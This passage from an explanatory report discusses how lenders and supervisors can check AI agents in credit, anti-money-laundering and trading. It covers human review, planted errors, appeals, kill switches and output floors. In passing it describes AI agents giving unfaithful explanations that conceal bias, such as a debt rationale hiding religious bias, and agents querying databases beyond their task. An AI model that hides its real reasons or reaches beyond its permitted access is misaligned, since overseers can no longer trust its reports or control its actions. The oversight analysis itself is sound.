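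A particular lender can't work out from any of this what it would lose, but it can measure that itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it tests a complex model and a scorecard on 10,000 past loans and lets each approve 8,000. The two agree on 7,600 approvals, and each approves 400 that the other refuses.

| Loans | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only by the complex model | 400 | 30 |
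| Approved only by the scorecard | 400 | 50 |

Choosing the scorecard would have meant 20 more defaults in 8,000 loans, raising the default rate by a quarter of a percentage point. If each default costs €6,000, the extra defaults cost €120,000, which the lender can compare with the cost of testing and defending the complex model's explanations. The estimate is rough because, with so few defaults, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 defaults. It also covers only people the lender had already approved. Nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, and the complex model might be better or worse than the scorecard at finding them.

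Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making this comparison a condition of using a complex model. Developers would have to show how much the model improves on simpler ones in various scenarios with substantially different inputs. That seems a reasonable minimum for credit, since it takes little work and may settle whether to use the complex model before anyone has to argue about the faithfulness of its explanations.

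### Leaving the decision to rules or a score

A lender can keep its language model for other tasks and make the decision with a scoring model and fixed rules. The language model collects the documents and extracts the figures before the decision, and afterwards either it or a template puts the computed reasons into words. This arrangement suits most consumer lending because the lender can test the reasons without relying on the language model to supply them.

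The language model can still change the outcome through the facts it supplies. Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,050 towards debts, a ratio of 35%. The agent reads a bank statement, counts one €450 payment twice and reports debt payments of €1,500, which raises the ratio to 50%. If 35% is the reference applicant's ratio in the car-loan example and 50% is the refused applicant's, the mistake lowers an otherwise ordinary applicant's score from 60 to 45. The applicant is wrongly refused even though the scoring model worked correctly and gave faithful reasons.

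The lender therefore has to check the extracted figures as well as the decision. It can use ordinary code to add up the payments in the bank's data, or show the applicant the figures before scoring. Applicants should be good at catching errors, since nearly everyone in Belton and colleagues' experiment spotted wrong data.

Fixed rules also ignore evidence that nobody anticipated, such as a letter explaining that an overdraft followed a hospital stay. The agent could send files with such letters to a loan officer. If the agent is allowed to weigh the letter itself, the language model is again making part of the decision.

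A related option, listed in a 2025 paper on supervising AI by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) and summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, is for insurers to use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional mathematical models. In lending, a firm could use a complex model to flag applicants whom the scorecard may have misjudged and pass their files to a person. The scorecard's reasons would remain accurate as long as a flag could never cause a refusal by itself.

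### Keeping agents to smaller tasks

When a firm can't explain a system well, the FSB recommends controls such as limits on what an agent may be used for. Breeden (2026), speaking as deputy governor of the Bank of England in *Agents of change*, said that many trading firms already use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

It is hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. Even a summary of a company's accounts can do harm if a lender bases a credit decision on it. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, describes auditors who follow data from a generative AI tool through a bank's credit models into its reserves for expected losses. A firm that classifies tools by their immediate output would miss these later uses.

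A firm can test its classification of an agent by replacing some of the agent's summaries with ones that a person wrote from the same documents, without telling the staff who use them. If this changes the final decisions more often than replacing one human-written summary with another does, the agent is influencing those decisions and its summaries need stricter checks. An agent's role can also grow after approval. The FSB advises firms to watch for agents that query databases they don't need for the task, and to limit agents' direct access to payment systems.

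Firms lose most of the benefit they wanted from agents with this approach. It is still a sensible place to start, because a firm can collect evidence about an agent's mistakes while those mistakes do little harm.

### Accepting a partial explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also argue for letting some firms use models they can't fully explain. If supervisors prohibited such models, banks and insurers might manage risks less well and serve customers worse. The FSB makes a similar allowance for some kinds of fraud detection, where a less explainable system may catch more fraud, but says that credit and insurance decisions may warrant more explanation. American Banker goes further and argues that not using models can be the riskier choice, because criminals can attack a bank with unvalidated AI tools while the bank's own defensive tools await approval. That argument is persuasive for cyber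 defence but much less so for loan refusals, where a lender usually has an adequate scorecard to fall back on.

The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe is narrow. The complex model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, fall only a little short of the standard for explanations, and not be too risky in its intended use. In return, the firm would have to:

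- test often whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, with some tests by third parties
- monitor its outputs after deployment
- strengthen its data controls and human oversight
- install automatic mechanisms that halt the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for uses with a large potential impact, be ready to stop using the model quickly if flaws appear.

The IAIS list contains many of the same elements. An insurer could deploy complex AI only with explanation tools such as Shapley values, choose a simpler model when the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, and make sure the system fails safely or brings in a person when conditions are unfamiliar. If an insurer can't make a system as explainable as it wants, the IAIS suggests documenting extra governance measures. The FSB's consultation is stricter. If added controls can't bring the risk within the firm's tolerance,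 the firm considers a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. The Bank of Japan announced that the FSB published its final report in October 2026, so anyone quoting the FSB's practices in a policy should use that version's wording.

These safeguards can miss an agent that refuses everyone from one postcode, because its results will be stable and pass every repeatability test. A waiver for an agent should therefore also require tests that alter its inputs, including facts it isn't supposed to use. Outcome testing helps less with loans than with fraud, because defaults can take years to appear and refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

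Bought models are even harder to deal with. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Under Japanese guidance, a firm may have to validate such a model on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, that rule would exclude nearly all language models.

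### Opaque models and bank capital

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and some have begun using AI for this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. A mistake in this calculation can leave a bank short of capital when borrowers default. But a complete ban would remove a reason for banks to develop better risk models.

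One proposed compromise is to allow well-performing complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or to apply a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the result of a standard method. Suppose the standard method requires €100 million and an opaque model produces a figure of €60 million. A 70% floor would require the bank to hold €70 million, and a stricter 85% floor would require €85 million. The stricter floor reduces the bank's benefit from using its model, but also limits the damage if the model is wrong.

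The floor works because a supervisor can limit the total without knowing how the model treated any single loan. Customers have no equivalent safeguard, since a lender can't compensate for an inaccurate refusal notice by holding more capital.

### Putting a person in the loop

Human review is the first remedy in most policies. The FSB thinks approval by a person may suit decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It also says that review is only a formality unless reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

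In 2026 several officials questioned how much of this work people can do. Breeden said in a speech that the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. A month earlier, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, had reported that executives from the Bank and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important. Under that approach, a named manager is accountable for what the agent does, whether or not anyone approved each action.

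These officials were mainly concerned with scale. Even with enough reviewers, an explanation may not help them catch errors. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an algorithm's exact rule were less likely to question a bad one. The participants were members of the public, so trained loan officers might do better, but the result casts doubt on whether a fluent account of a refusal will make a reviewer more critical. Gema and colleagues' monitoring model also did little or no better when it read the trace.

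A lender can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting faulty recommendations among the real ones. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 refusals a week and 50 are wrong. The reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones but also overturn 2% of the 950 correct ones.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly refused | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants wrongly approved | 0 | 19 |
| Review time at ten minutes a file | 0 hours | 167 hours |

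The review prevents 30 wrongful refusals, but it adds 19 bad loans and takes the work of about four full-time employees. It may be worthwhile, but the approval rate can't show whether it is. These reviewers accept about 95% of the agent's recommendations, and a team that overturned 5% of the files at random would have the same rate. The FSB recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Planting errors for them to find can show whether they are careless or the agent is good.

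The order of work probably matters too. If the loan officer records a decision from the file before seeing the agent's decision, the two judgments are independent and the lender can count how often they differ. This takes longer, so a lender may want to reserve it for a random sample and for files that meet a trigger. The FSB lists a low confidence score from the AI as one example of a trigger, but the lender should check that low scores go with mistakes before relying on them. Events in the action log, such as a tool that timed out or a score within three points of the pass mark, don't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence.

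### Letting the customer object

Customers know things about themselves that the agent and the reviewer can't see. For example, an applicant will usually notice at once if someone else's debts are on their file. The FSB counts an appeals process as a form of human oversight and gives the example of a customer who suspects that an AI-assisted loan refusal was biased. Borrowers in the European Union already have a right to ask for a review.

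An appeal works only if the customer knows enough to object. In Arcuschin and colleagues' religion example, the refused applicant would have read only a sensible paragraph about debt, and so had no reason to complain about religious bias.

Appeals can also distort estimates of the agent's error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, but only 12 of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 28 who were correctly refused. If the lender overturns those 12 refusals, the overturn rate is 30%, although the true error rate is 5% and 38 wrongful refusals remain unchallenged. The lender should therefore recheck a random sample of unchallenged refusals. It should also give appeals to someone who can correct the record, because the agent will probably reach the same result from the same faulty file.

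Every lender should have an appeals process, which costs less than reviewing every decision. But it relies on the people harmed by errors to find them, so it is a poor substitute for the other checks.

### Three decisions, three sets of checks

Which option makes sense depends on who needs the explanation and on whether the firm will ever find out that a decision was wrong.

| Decision | Explanation worth requiring | What can replace a fuller explanation |
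|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan refusal | Every principal reason, tested by changing the cited facts and rescoring | Nothing; if the lender can't establish the reasons, a person decides afresh |
| Money-laundering alert | The transactions and records behind the outcome, especially when the agent closes the alert | A second investigation of a random sample of closed alerts, and planted cases |
| Trading agent's order | The order's purpose, the data behind it and the permission for it | Limits in separate software, a means of stopping the agent, and simulations of many agents |

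A lender that refuses a consumer loan owes the applicant an explanation, and good results elsewhere don't replace it. Under American law, a lender whose AI agent cut defaults by a third would still have to give accurate reasons for a refusal. A supervisor can't waive the applicant's right to those reasons, though it might waive its own expectations about model risk. The safest design is therefore to let rules and a scoring model, rather than the agent, decide whether to lend.

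Suppose a language model has to judge bank statements itself, and it cites an overdraft when refusing a loan. If it refuses just as often after the lender removes the overdraft, the lender doesn't know why the loan was refused. A loan officer should then decide from the original documents and write down the reasons, rather than sign the model's failed explanation.

Anti-money-laundering software flags unusual payments, and an analyst or an AI agent investigates each alert and closes or escalates it. An unfaithful explanation does less damage when the agent escalates an alert than when it closes one, because an analyst will look at the transactions again and can reject the suspicion. When the agent escalates, it therefore mainly has to supply leads that the analyst can check against the bank's records.

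Closing an alert deserves more scrutiny than escalating one because nobody may look at it again. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts and closes 9,000, and 1% of those closures are wrong. Analysts will re-examine the 1,000 escalated alerts, but the 90 suspicious cases closed by mistake may never be reviewed. For each closure, the bank should require the records that dispelled the suspicion, such as an invoice that matches the payment. Those records must come from the run that closed the alert, because agents in Khatchadourian's tests usually reached the same decision when rerun but often made different searches.

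The bank can then have analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's explanations. A sample of 300 would contain about three of the wrongful closures. The bank can also plant invented cases that follow known laundering patterns and count how many the agent escalates.

The FSB's tolerance for opaque fraud detection applies only partly to money laundering detection. Fraud victims complain, so a bank soon learns what its system missed. Successful money laundering produces no complaint, which makes outcome testing weaker and the sample of closed alerts more important. Appeals can't make up for the weaker testing, because a bank generally may not tell customers that it has reported them.

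The reason for a single order from a trading agent usually matters less than whether the agent had permission to place it and how much the firm could lose. Separate software can check both before the order leaves the firm. In a small test that Ren and colleagues describe, this worked far better than putting rules in the agent's prompt. The FSB suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. For smaller and faster orders, the limits have to work without human oversight.

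The firm also needs a way to stop the agent. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called for one. Stopping an agent doesn't close its positions, so a trader or a simpler program has to be ready to manage them. The FSB's examples include gradual versions, in which a system moves from autonomous to human operation in stages.

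A faithful explanation is more valuable if a supervisor suspects manipulation, because whether an order was lawful can then depend on its purpose. The agent's written account of its purpose would be weak evidence on its own, so the firm should also keep the inputs. A tester can then change them to see what the agent was responding to.

Even a perfect explanation of every order would miss the danger of many firms' agents making the same trade at once. Suppose 20 firms' agents read the same news and each sells €10 million of the same bond. Every order is within its firm's limit and has an accurate explanation, but together they put €200 million of the bond on the market within minutes. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this kind of interaction in November, and that the Bank warned of greater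 volatility and pressure on liquidity.

No firm can detect the problem from its own records. Breeden described work with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations that could show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The results could help authorities decide whether markets need guardrails that limit or stop trading across all firms when faulty AI models cause a crash.
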